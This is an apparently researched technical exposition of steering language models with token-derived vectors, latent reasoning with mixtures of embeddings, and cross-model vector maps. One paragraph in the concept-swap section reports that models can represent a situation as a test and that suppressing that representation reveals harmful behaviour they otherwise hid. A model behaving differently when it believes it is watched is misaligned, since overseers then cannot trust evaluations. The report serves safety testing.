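In the middle of the model, J-lens vectors take the place of output vectors, since they already include the average effect of the later layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* uses this rule for steering and for predicting the change in each token's score:

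$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r\, \hat v_s, \qquad \Delta s_t \approx \frac{\alpha r}{\sigma}\, v_t^\top \hat v_s$$

Here $\hat v_s$ is the J-lens vector of s scaled to length 1, r is the median length of the activations at that layer, and σ is the number the final normalisation divides by. The factor in front is the same for all tokens, so one can predict which words will rise when steering towards "dog" before running the model, by taking the inner product of the dog vector with every other J-lens vector. For example, "puppy" should rank above "carburetor".

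The paper checked the rule on 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In each model, it steered towards 300 words, one at a time, and measured how the log-probabilities of 1,500 candidate words changed. It applied the push 53% of the way through the model, with α = 1, at every position except the first few. Pushing at many positions suits the J-lens, which counts effects on later positions as well as the current one.

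Measured log-probabilities need a correction before they can be compared with the predictions. When the target word's probability rises sharply, all the others must fall, so each target word shifts the whole list by a constant. Some candidates may also rise whatever the target. Subtracting the average for each target and the average for each candidate removes both effects and leaves only what is specific to each pair of target and candidate.

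In 18 of the 19 models, the target became the most probable token for 92–100% of the words. In Qwen3-8B, it did so for 52% of the words, but for 98.7% when the push came at 73% of the depth. Across all 19 models, the predicted and measured side effects had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled.

That is better than one might expect, because the formula assumes a small change and this push was as long as a typical activation, enough to turn the activation by 45 degrees if the two are perpendicular. Still, with a rank correlation of 0.70, many individual shifts may be out of the predicted order, and the correlation doesn't measure whether the formula predicts their size. The test also doesn't show that a model steered this hard can write sensible text. At 87% of the depth, the models' own J-lens vectors raised the log-probability of the target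 word by 17.3 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 30 million. A push that strong probably overrides the words that would fit the text.

### Turning up feed-forward values

Steering with vocabulary labels is older than the J-lens. In 2022, Geva and colleagues used feed-forward values, which the model adds to the residual stream anyway. Raising the weight on a value $v_i$ by an amount c adds $c\,v_i$ to the stream. If one ignores the layers that follow, this multiplies the probability of each token t by

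$$\exp(c\, u_t^\top v_i)$$

before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With c = 2, a token that has an inner product of 1 with the value becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a token with an inner product of 0. The top tokens of a value thus indicate which words one promotes by turning it up.

This works only for values with a clear theme. Graduate students looked for shared concepts among the top 30 tokens of 120 randomly chosen values from the smallest GPT-2. They assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For many values, most of the top tokens fit no concept the students found, so anyone steering the model has to pick out the values with a clear theme.

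Turning values up rather than down fits how feed-forward layers seem to work. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the model's eventual prediction to the top of the list of candidate tokens, where it stayed. The ten values that contributed most in that layer gave this token an average score of 1.3. When a layer instead pushed the leading token down the list, the ten values that contributed most gave that token an average score of 0.1. The leading token fell mostly because other tokens overtook it, rather than because the layer lowered its score.

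Geva and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50% by increasing the weights of only ten values. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 values. This result doesn't show that the model normally relies on these ten to avoid toxic language. Adding a vector shows that later layers respond to it, but testing whether the model needs the vector requires removing it. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test on values related to correct answers in a puzzle-solving model, and setting them to zero weakened the model's verdict without changing it.

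### LM-Steer

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, change the output vectors instead of the activations. Their method, LM-Steer, learns one d by d matrix W for each style and replaces every output vector with

$$u_t' = (I + \varepsilon W)\,u_t$$

The number ε sets the strength and direction of the change. Training adjusts only W, to make texts with the desired style more probable when ε is positive. If examples of the opposite style are available, training also makes those more probable when ε is negative. For GPT-2 large, W has 1.6 million entries, about 0.2% of the model's size.

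The same scores result from changing the last activation and leaving the output vectors alone:

$$h^\top (I + \varepsilon W)\,u_t = \big((I + \varepsilon W^\top)h\big)^\top u_t$$

LM-Steer adds $\varepsilon W^\top h$ to the activation $h$, so the change depends on the activation. Adding a fixed vector $b$ would instead change the score of token $t$ by $b^\top u_t$ in every context. Han and colleagues include a similar method as a baseline, which they call a soft blacklist. It learns a constant bonus or penalty for each token.

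They tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts that can lead GPT-2 to write toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic classifier rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The table also gives perplexity, a rough measure of fluency that is low when GPT-2 large assigns the text a high probability. DExperts corrects the model's scores with two extra models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and MuCoLa searches for text that a classifier rates well.

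| Method | Model size | Highest toxicity per prompt, average | Probability of toxicity above 0.5 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 117M | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| LoRA | 762M | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 |
| DExperts | 762M | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| MuCoLa | 762M | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.9 |
| Soft blacklist | 762M | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 |
| LM-Steer | 345M | 0.215 | 0.059 | 43.6 |
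| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 |

LM-Steer has the lowest toxicity, but its best result also has the highest perplexity in the table. At the same model size, the soft blacklist's toxicity is not much higher, and its perplexity is much lower. Much of this task therefore seems to be avoiding certain words, which doesn't require adapting the steering to the context.

Human readers found a smaller difference in toxicity than the classifier measured. Four students compared 50 of LM-Steer's texts with 50 from unmodified GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19%, with ties in the rest. If each student made 50 comparisons, that is 49 judgements against 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of GPT-2's text is harmless, whereas the automatic measure uses only the most toxic of 25 attempts.

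Adapting to the context matters more for sentiment. Han and colleagues used prompts that unmodified GPT-2 never continued positively. With LM-Steer on GPT-2 large, 41% of the continuations were positive, compared with 36% for DExperts and 26% for the soft blacklist. When steering from positive prompts to negative text, LM-Steer left 55% of the continuations positive, which was better than the soft blacklist (74%) but clearly worse than DExperts (36%).

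One can also adjust ε after training. As it rose from −0.005 to 0.005, continuations of the same prompt went from insults to a remark about Netflix. Adding the matrices for two styles combines the styles, although sentiment and toxicity influence each other because negative text is more often toxic. Training on only 30 examples lowered the first toxicity measure to 0.322. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method works through word choice, which limits it on tasks such as controlling syntax or the logic of an argument.

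### Swapping one concept for another

Adding a vector makes a concept stronger but leaves any competing concept in place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a swap that replaces one concept with another. To exchange token s for token t at a given layer:

1. Put their two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, $V = [v_s\; v_t]$.
2. Multiply the activation by the pseudoinverse of V. This gives two coefficients, $c = V^+ h$, for the weighted sum of the two vectors that comes closest to h.
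3. Exchange the two coefficients. Call the result $c'$.
4. Write the difference back into the activation: $h \leftarrow h + V(c' - c)$.

Coefficients are not unique when we use the whole vocabulary, but they are when we use only two vectors that point in different directions. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

We can illustrate this in the toy model by adding a third dimension, in which all the token vectors are zero, and using the output vectors as J-lens vectors. An activation made of 2 of red, 0.5 of apple and 5 in the third dimension is (2.4, 0.3, 5). The pseudoinverse recovers the coefficients 2 and 0.5. Exchanging them gives 0.5 of red plus 2 of apple, with the third entry unchanged, or (2.1, 1.2, 5). Ordinary scores would not work as coefficients because the two vectors overlap. The original activation scores 2.4 on red and 2.1 on apple, so exchanging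 those numbers would produce only a fifth of the change.

The last two steps simplify to

$$h \leftarrow h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

A swap is thus a push from s towards t, and the activation determines its size. If the first concept is barely present, $c_s$ is small and the swap does very little.

Gurnee and colleagues usually applied the swap at every position and over a range of middle layers. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from 8 to 6, though neither animal appears in the prompt. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. On 50 two-step questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5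 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A simpler explanation is that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", just as red overlaps with apple, so the swap changes the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers at different depths. If the overlap were responsible, both should work at the same depth. The swaps of intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the swapped concept.

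Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one swap works for many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, because the swap doesn't depend on the question. They tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 trials when they doubled the swap's strength.

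Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly aligned with the activation, as expected from the formula above. For numbers, the alignment may be weak because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in a direction that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match.

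Removing a direction is also useful in safety testing. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in a model's J-lens readings during a test, which suggests that the model represents the situation as a test. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing the directions for these words can bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

### Splitting a concept vector in two

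Even when swapping J-lens directions works, some other direction for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used the concept vectors they had built from "Tell me about" prompts, without the J-lens. They used gradient pursuit to split each vector into a remainder and a J-space part, a sum of 16 J-lens vectors that has only 6–7% of the variance.

They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every position, they swapped the chosen item for another and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five. All the swaps had the same overall size.

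| Vectors used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coefficients at their original values in all layers, so that later layers could not write the concept back into the J-space, the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

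Giving all the swaps the same size makes the directions comparable but changes their natural proportions. A part with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so matching the sizes enlarges it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that J-space directions are much more effective for their length, but not how much each part contributes in an unaltered model.

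The task also favours J-lens vectors, because the model has to say a word and the J-lens selects directions by how much they raise the chance of saying a word. A second version avoids most of this circularity by using two-step questions, where the swapped concept is not the answer, and by building the concept vectors from prompts that imply the concept in different ways. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance and redirected the answer in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 60% for plain J-lens vectors. The remainder redirected the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the J-space coefficients were held fixed. The remainder therefore affects reasoning, but mostly through the J-space in later layers.

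Another experiment shows that adding a J-lens vector doesn't always make a model say the vector's word immediately. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" over the user's message. In its reply, the model didn't mention lightning until it had to name the thought. In the tests on the 19 models, by contrast, a strong push at nearly all positions made the target word rank first.

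### Tasks that a swap leaves unchanged

The swap doesn't affect some tasks that use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. Asked to name the language, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages, and the language's name appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in all the tasks.

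Line lengths gave a similar result. In passages with line breaks at a regular width, the model can tell how many characters fit on a line. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. When they asked for the line length, the answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number as a word, it changed from F to S. When the model was just continuing the text, the swap didn't change where it broke the line, and no numbers appeared in the readings.

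Steering by token directions should therefore change what a model reports and concludes more than what it does routinely. However, the tests covered a narrow range of tasks, with eight passages for language and eleven for line length. Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic, but they have no independent criterion for which tasks are automatic and suggest that one could define the term by whether a task needs the J-space.

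### Steering with input embeddings

The choice of token vector matters as much as the choice of token. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B from a source word, such as "treasury", to a target word, such as "bank", in *AutoLexSteer*. The first subtracts the source's input embedding from the target's. The second subtracts the model's average activation on prompts that hint at the source from its average activation on prompts that hint at the target. They call the result a Hangman vector, after the word game. For example, a prompt for "bank" asks the model to guess a word from "money, finance, teller, account", while one for "treasury" uses "money, finance, bonds, reserve".

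They scaled both vectors to the same length and added them at layer 11 while the model completed sentences for 15 target words. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o rated how clearly each completion shifted towards the target. They also measured how much perplexity rose compared with the unsteered model.

| Word that the sentence suggests | Embedding difference: rating | Embedding difference: perplexity rise | Hangman: rating | Hangman: perplexity rise |
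|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 0.43 | 2.17 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Source word | 0.21 | 1.71 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated word | 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The embedding difference often brings out the target word but not its intended meaning or context. Without steering, the model completed "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury for safekeeping". With the embedding difference, it wrote "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", while with the Hangman vector it wrote "bank for safekeeping". In another example using the embedding difference, the ambulance still took the patient to a hospital, "where the clinic staff attended to him". The embedding difference also disturbed unrelated sentences, which the Hangman vector barely affected.

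This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of J-lens swaps, because an input embedding is suited to the first layer, and the activation at layer 11 has already been through a third of the model. Wang and colleagues didn't test J-lens vectors, which include a correction for depth. They tested the baseline at the strength and layer that worked best for the Hangman vector, which would normally put the baseline at a disadvantage, but they report that no other settings made it work well.

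Correcting for depth can't separate a river bank from a financial bank, because a token has one vector for all its meanings. The same is true of J-lens vectors. A Hangman vector can separate the two because it gets its meaning from the clues, but someone has to produce and filter those clues. Wang and colleagues automated this with GPT-4o, which generated 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, of which about 130 passed the filters.

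Even hangman vectors were rated only 0.66 out of 2 when the sentence suggested the source word, the case most like a swap. A vector built to replace "treasury" did not reliably replace "lender". Averaging the vectors for five source words raised the rating to 0.79. The averaged vector also worked to some extent on related words that were not used to build it, with a rating of 0.59.

### Dual vectors as targets

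The methods above push an activation along a direction. Gu and colleagues instead move it toward a specific target, the dual vector of the correct answer. They use this to improve in-context learning, where a prompt has room for only a few examples and results can depend on which examples are chosen, how they are formatted and what order they are in.

A small trained network moves the language model's last activation towards the dual vector of its label, while the language model stays fixed. The network first reweights the activation's entries, then applies a few ordinary neural-network layers and a normalisation. After training, examples with the same label, such as "positive" for a film review, cluster around that label's dual vector. To classify a new input, the method passes its last activation through the same network and predicts the label whose dual vector is most similar to the output.

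Gu and colleagues compared this with ordinary in-context learning and with KNN prompting, which stores the model's output distributions for labelled examples and classifies a new input by its nearest matches. Their method performed best on average over eight datasets, followed by KNN prompting and then ordinary in-context learning. The gains averaged 15.3% across all models and were largest on the two Gemma 2 models. The method also took about half the computing time.

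Ordinary in-context learning is a weak baseline here because its prompts held between 2 and 16 examples per class, while the small network can learn from all the available labelled examples, 120,000 in one dataset. KNN prompting is a fairer comparison because it also uses examples outside the prompt. Training the same network with ordinary output vectors as the targets would test whether the dual vectors themselves help.

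## Feeding mixtures of token embeddings back as input

Steering changes a model's activations partway through its layers. One can also change what the model reads in the first place. When a language model reasons in writing, its next input is the embedding of the token it just picked. The probabilities of the other tokens don't enter that input, although later positions can still attend to most of the activations behind them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, instead feed back an average of the input embeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities:

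$$e_{\text{next}} = \sum_t p_t\, e_t = E^\top p$$

The method needs no training. In practice it keeps only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities so they add up to one. Once the marker that ends the reasoning becomes the most probable token, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

### One step with three candidates

Suppose the toy model ties its matrices, so that the vectors of red, round and apple are also its input embeddings. It predicts red with probability 0.35, round with 0.40 and apple with 0.25. Picking the most probable token would feed back round, or (0, 1). Soft Thinking feeds back

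$$0.35\,(1, 0) + 0.40\,(0, 1) + 0.25\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0.55,\ 0.55)$$

This mixture has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to apple, the least likely candidate, and 0.71 to each of the other two, because apple's embedding lies between theirs. This should happen less often in a real model, where input embeddings are mostly close to perpendicular.

The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the mixture always lies in the convex hull of the candidates' embeddings (the region they enclose), which here is a triangle.

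### Feeding back the last activation

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, which feeds back the normalised last activation instead of a mixture of token embeddings. This vector need not be near the embeddings of likely tokens. In the toy model, the only activation that gives the probabilities above is (−1.04, −0.91), which points in almost exactly the opposite direction to the mixture. This is possible because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so all three scores can be negative.

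A model therefore has to learn to read these vectors. Coconut's training starts from examples with written reasoning, and each stage replaces one more written step with one or more fed-back activations. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same loop in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, without training it to do this, the model solved no problems on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) or LiveCodeBench (programming) and always ran to the limit of 32,768 generation steps.

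They attribute the failure to the separate input and output matrices of large models. Tying the matrices may not prevent it. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, found that last activations and input embeddings occupy clearly separate regions in Llama-3.2-1B, which has tied matrices.

Mixtures inside the convex hull of the token embeddings can also fail. When QwQ-32B was given an unweighted average of the five most probable tokens' embeddings, it solved only 6.66% of the AIME problems and 7.49% of the programming tasks. The model seems to handle mixtures well mainly when one token has most of the weight.

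### Weights that reward agreement

Soft Thinking's weights take no account of whether the candidates' embeddings are similar. GEAR, a rule from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Comm*, gives more weight to candidates that resemble other likely candidates. It first computes each candidate's support, then multiplies the probability by it:

$$s_i = \sum_j p_j \exp\big(\cos(e_i, e_j) - 1\big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i s_i}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

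The next input is the average of the original embeddings, weighted by q. The exponential is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0.37 for two perpendicular ones. The support for apple is 0.25 from itself, 0.82 × 0.35 from red and 0.67 × 0.40 from round, or 0.80 in total.

| | red | round | apple | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Thinking weights | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.55, 0.55) |
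| Support | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | |
| GEAR weights | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | (0.56, 0.55) |
| Squared probabilities, rescaled | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | (0.50, 0.57) |

A candidate gains weight if its support is above the probability-weighted average, which is 0.73 here. "Apple" gains weight because it resembles both other candidates, and "round" loses weight despite being the most probable. This rule never lowers the probability-weighted average similarity between candidates, and leaves it unchanged only if the weights don't change.

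Each candidate also supports itself, which favours tokens that are already likely. If the three embeddings were perpendicular, the GEAR weights would be 0.35, 0.42 and 0.22, slightly sharper than the original probabilities. Real models may usually give similar results, except when the candidates include variants of the same word.

Wang and colleagues tested GEAR as part of a system that sends messages between models. Qwen3-8B reasoned in mixtures of token embeddings. The smaller Qwen3-4B received the last 40 steps of that reasoning and some J-lens readings, then wrote the answer. Compared with Soft Thinking weights, GEAR raised accuracy by 3.40 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and by 5.56 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The second gain is about 11 questions, averaged over three runs.

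The weights in the last row of the table served as a control for sharpening. GEAR scored 3.20 and 4.55 points higher, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that similarity between different candidates helps. But squaring sharpens the distribution much more than GEAR does, so mild sharpening alone might account for part of the gain. A fairer control would give every pair of different tokens the same similarity. Both alternatives also had to run for as many steps as GEAR took on each question, which may not have suited them. Because the first model never wrote an answer, the comparison doesn't show whether GEAR improves a model that works alone.

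### Whether a mixture keeps several lines of reasoning open

Zhang and colleagues argue that mixtures let a model explore many lines of reasoning at once. The probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over every token the model might choose next, and they approximate it by moving the average inside:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p_t\, p(y \mid x, e_t) \approx p\Big(y \,\Big|\, x, \sum_t p_t e_t\Big)$$

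Repeating this at every step replaces an exponential number of written chains with a single run. The two sides are equal if the answer's probability is a linear function of the input embedding. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, and Zhang and colleagues give no estimate of the error, so only experiments can show whether a model behaves this way.

Their accuracy results provide only indirect evidence. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average from 83.84% to 86.32% with 11.6% fewer steps. Two other models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. These figures depend on an extra rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning after a long run of confident predictions, because a model that reads mixtures for too long may start to repeat itself. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B scored 73.33% on AIME 2024 and 56.98% on LiveCodeBench, below the 76.88% and 62.00% it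 scored with ordinary written reasoning. With Cold Stop, it scored 83.33% and 62.72%, so the whole gain on these two benchmarks came from stopping early. Zhang and colleagues don't report how written reasoning does with the same rule, and they chose the stopping thresholds that gave the best results.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found no gain when they ran Zhang and colleagues' code with fixed settings. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks. "Greedy text" always picks the most probable token, and "sampled text" draws each token at random according to its probability.

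| Model | Greedy text | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

To find out why, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after reading the mixture with its predictions after reading the top token alone and the second token alone. The prediction from the mixture was nearly always the same as the one from the top token, and often almost as different as possible from the one from the second token. The reasoning therefore tends to follow the same path as greedy decoding.

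This could mean that the top token had nearly all the weight. Wu and colleagues also picked steps where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens to see which token's continuation each layer resembled. Traces of both grew over the first two or three layers. After that, the lens output came to include all the top words predicted from the first token, while those from the second faded. The later layers therefore settled on one token even when the mixture was fairly balanced. This is the strongest evidence against parallel reasoning in models that weren't trained to use mixtures, though the logit lens could miss an alternative represented in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode.

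Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. At every fiftieth step, they replaced the mixture with the top token's embedding and compared the resulting activations. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B. These results are weaker evidence about how the layers treat a mixture than they seem, because the mixtures were already close to single tokens. The average entropy of the weights in QwQ-32B was 0.18 nats, about the same as for two tokens weighted 96% and 4%.

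When several tokens did share the weight, they were often alternatives such as "(" and "{". Carrying both forward would keep different formatting options open without helping the model explore different solutions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore doubt that mixing tokens is the right aim, and suggest that useful parallel reasoning would need to combine whole strategies.

### Adding randomness

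Wu and colleagues' remedy is to add a random number $g_t$ to the logarithm of each token's probability before computing the weights:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_t + g_t)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, so each token's chance of getting the largest weight equals its original probability. The temperature τ, usually 0.5, controls how evenly the weight is spread. In the toy example, noise of 0.1 for red, 0.3 for round and 1.2 for apple would give weights of 0.13, 0.26 and 0.61, so apple would make up most of the mixture this time.

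With this change, Soft Thinking beat sampled text by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average. Most of its improvement over the plain version could come from restoring random choice, which sampled text already has. The small lead over sampled text suggests that the minor tokens in a mixture contribute something, but it doesn't show that the model reasons along several paths.

Randomness also makes reinforcement learning possible, because the model can then try different solutions and training can reinforce those that work. Plain Soft Thinking cannot explore in this way, as *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out, because it always produces the same mixture from the same context. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) solves this with Gumbel noise, while *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to the input embedding and trains models on chains of hundreds of mixtures. In the second paper's comparisons, models did best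 when they were trained with mixtures and then answered questions using ordinary tokens. Mixtures may therefore be more useful for exploration during training than for carrying information afterwards.

### Training a model to reason in superposition

Deng and colleagues accept that mixtures without training amount to greedy decoding, but argue that a model can learn to hold several chains of reasoning in one input, which they call a superposition. Their method, Latent-SFT, works in four steps:

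1. Cut a written solution into short segments, such as two tokens each, and insert a placeholder after each segment.
2. Let a copy of the model compute an activation h at each placeholder, and turn it into weights $\alpha = \text{softmax}(Uh)$ and a mixture $E^\top\alpha$.
3. Train this copy and the model together so that the rest of the solution can be recovered from the mixtures.
4. Train the model to predict the weights α by itself, with Gumbel noise added to them so that it doesn't memorise exact values.

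Their definition allows any linear combination of embeddings. That alone would exclude almost no vectors, since the embeddings of a whole vocabulary usually span the space. The softmax restricts each mixture to the convex hull of the embeddings.

That restriction seems to help. On four sets of simpler mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-1B averaged 55.8% with mixtures and 47.7% with raw activations under the same procedure. A model trained on written reasoning scored 53.8% and needed about 5.5 times as many steps. With a 7B model on AIME 2024, mixtures scored 19.2%, raw activations 7.8% and written reasoning 17.7%. The AIME comparison is unfair to written reasoning, because all methods had a limit of about 4,000 steps and the written solutions averaged 4,016.

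To test for superposition, Deng and colleagues wrote alternative solutions to the same problems and measured how far the weights at each step supported each one. On average, the support was spread over three to four solutions. But alternative solutions to one problem share many numbers and operations, and two in the paper's example begin with the same calculation. The measure also doesn't show whether the model uses everything the weights contain. A more direct test would be to remove all but the top token from each mixture and check whether accuracy falls.

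Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Coconut. The task was to follow a chain of statements such as "every dax is a wug" and choose between two conclusions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three other pretrained models, then removed the fed-back activations, and accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the readings at the first step, so the models had apparently learned to find it directly from the question. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites further evidence against superposition in trained models. In controlled tests, neither Coconut nor CODI, a related method, benefited from training on several valid solutions per question.

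Small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch behaved differently. Their fed-back activations put most weight on the correct next step and some on other possible steps. Removing them cut the accuracy of a two-layer model from 94.5% to 13.8%. If the task still offered two options, 13.8% is far below chance, so the removal probably also confused the model about the format. The weights are therefore better evidence than the accuracy drop that these models keep alternatives open.

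Width mattered more than depth. At about 15 million parameters, a two-layer model with a width of 768 reached 96.0%, while a 12-layer model with a width of 320 reached 72.4%. The vocabulary had only 40 tokens, so in the wider model each token could have its own direction and one vector could hold a separate weight for every token. Ordinary language models have several tokens per dimension, so they can't do this for their whole vocabulary. Having more dimensions than tokens isn't enough, though, since two-layer models with a width of 64 reached only 64.9%.

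## Mapping vectors from one model to another through shared tokens

We can't compare the activations of two models entry by entry, because their widths may differ, and even when the widths match, training doesn't tie a coordinate in one model to the same coordinate in the other. But if both models have a vector for the token "France", those two vectors form a matched pair, and a shared vocabulary supplies tens of thousands of such pairs. Researchers fit a linear map to these pairs and then apply it to vectors that have no token label, such as activations and steering vectors.

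The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues learned linear maps between English and Spanish word vectors, as Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) recount in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so a map between two of them is unlikely to fit well by chance. A map from Llama 3.2 1B, whose token vectors have 2,048 dimensions, has 2,048 unknowns for each coordinate it predicts. With 100,000 matched tokens, there are about 49 equations per unknown.

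### Two maps from the same token pairs

Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the output matrices of models A and B, reduced to the tokens they share and with the rows in the same order. Suppose we want an activation to keep its scores. Its counterpart in B is then the $h_B$ that minimises $\|U_B h_B - U_A h_A\|^2$, and the pseudoinverse gives it directly:

$$h_B = T h_A, \qquad T = U_B^+ U_A$$

Dar and colleagues call this stitching. The scores rarely carry over exactly, because the score lists that A and B can produce lie in different low-dimensional subspaces of vocabulary space. T gives the activation whose scores come closest.

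Suppose instead that we want each token vector of A to land on the same token's vector in B. Minimising $\sum_t \|M u_t^A - u_t^B\|^2$ gives a different map, which Lee and colleagues use in a method called Emb2Emb:

$$M = (U_A^+ U_B)^\top$$

To see how the two maps are related, write $C = U_B^\top U_A$, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the frame operators $U_A^\top U_A$ and $U_B^\top U_B$. Then

$$T = S_B^{-1} C, \qquad M = C S_A^{-1}$$

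Stitching corrects for the overlaps among B's token vectors, while Emb2Emb corrects for the overlaps among A's. If both output matrices have orthonormal columns, both frame operators are the identity and the two maps are the same. If both sets of token vectors are tight frames, the maps differ only by a constant factor.

Take the toy model with red, round and apple as model A. Let model B have the same output vectors with the first coordinate doubled, so that red is (2, 0), round is (0, 1) and apple is (1.6, 0.6). The two maps carry A's activation (0.8, 0.6), with its scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, to different places:

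| Map | Vector in B | Score on red | Score on round | Score on apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Emb2Emb | (1.6, 0.6) | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.92 |

Stitching halves the first coordinate to compensate for B's longer token vectors, so every score stays the same. Emb2Emb maps A's apple vector exactly to B's apple vector, but as an activation in B this vector scores highest on red. In general, if B's token vectors are K times A's for some invertible matrix K, then the Emb2Emb matrix M is K and the stitching matrix T is the transpose of K's inverse. M and T are equal only if K is a rotation or a reflection.

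### Aligned layers and stitched classifiers

Dar and colleagues tested whether vocabulary space makes separately trained models comparable. They used two versions of BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. The versions differed only in the random seed used for training. They projected the weights of every layer into vocabulary space and compared each layer of one model with each layer of the other. Layers with the same number tended to match. This pattern did not appear when they compared the weights in the models' own coordinates.

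The direct comparison is a weak baseline because it was bound to fail, given that the two models' coordinates are unrelated. A map fitted to activations on the same texts, without any token labels, would be a fairer baseline. The match in vocabulary space is still informative. It is somewhat surprising in BERT, because the algebra assumes a linear output step and BERT has a nonlinear layer before the output matrix.

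Stitching a whole classifier was much less reliable. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned one model to classify IMDB reviews, then translated its representations into a second model that had only general pretraining. The map wasn't trained for the task either. The combination reached about 70% accuracy in only 3 of 11 runs, where guessing gives 50%.

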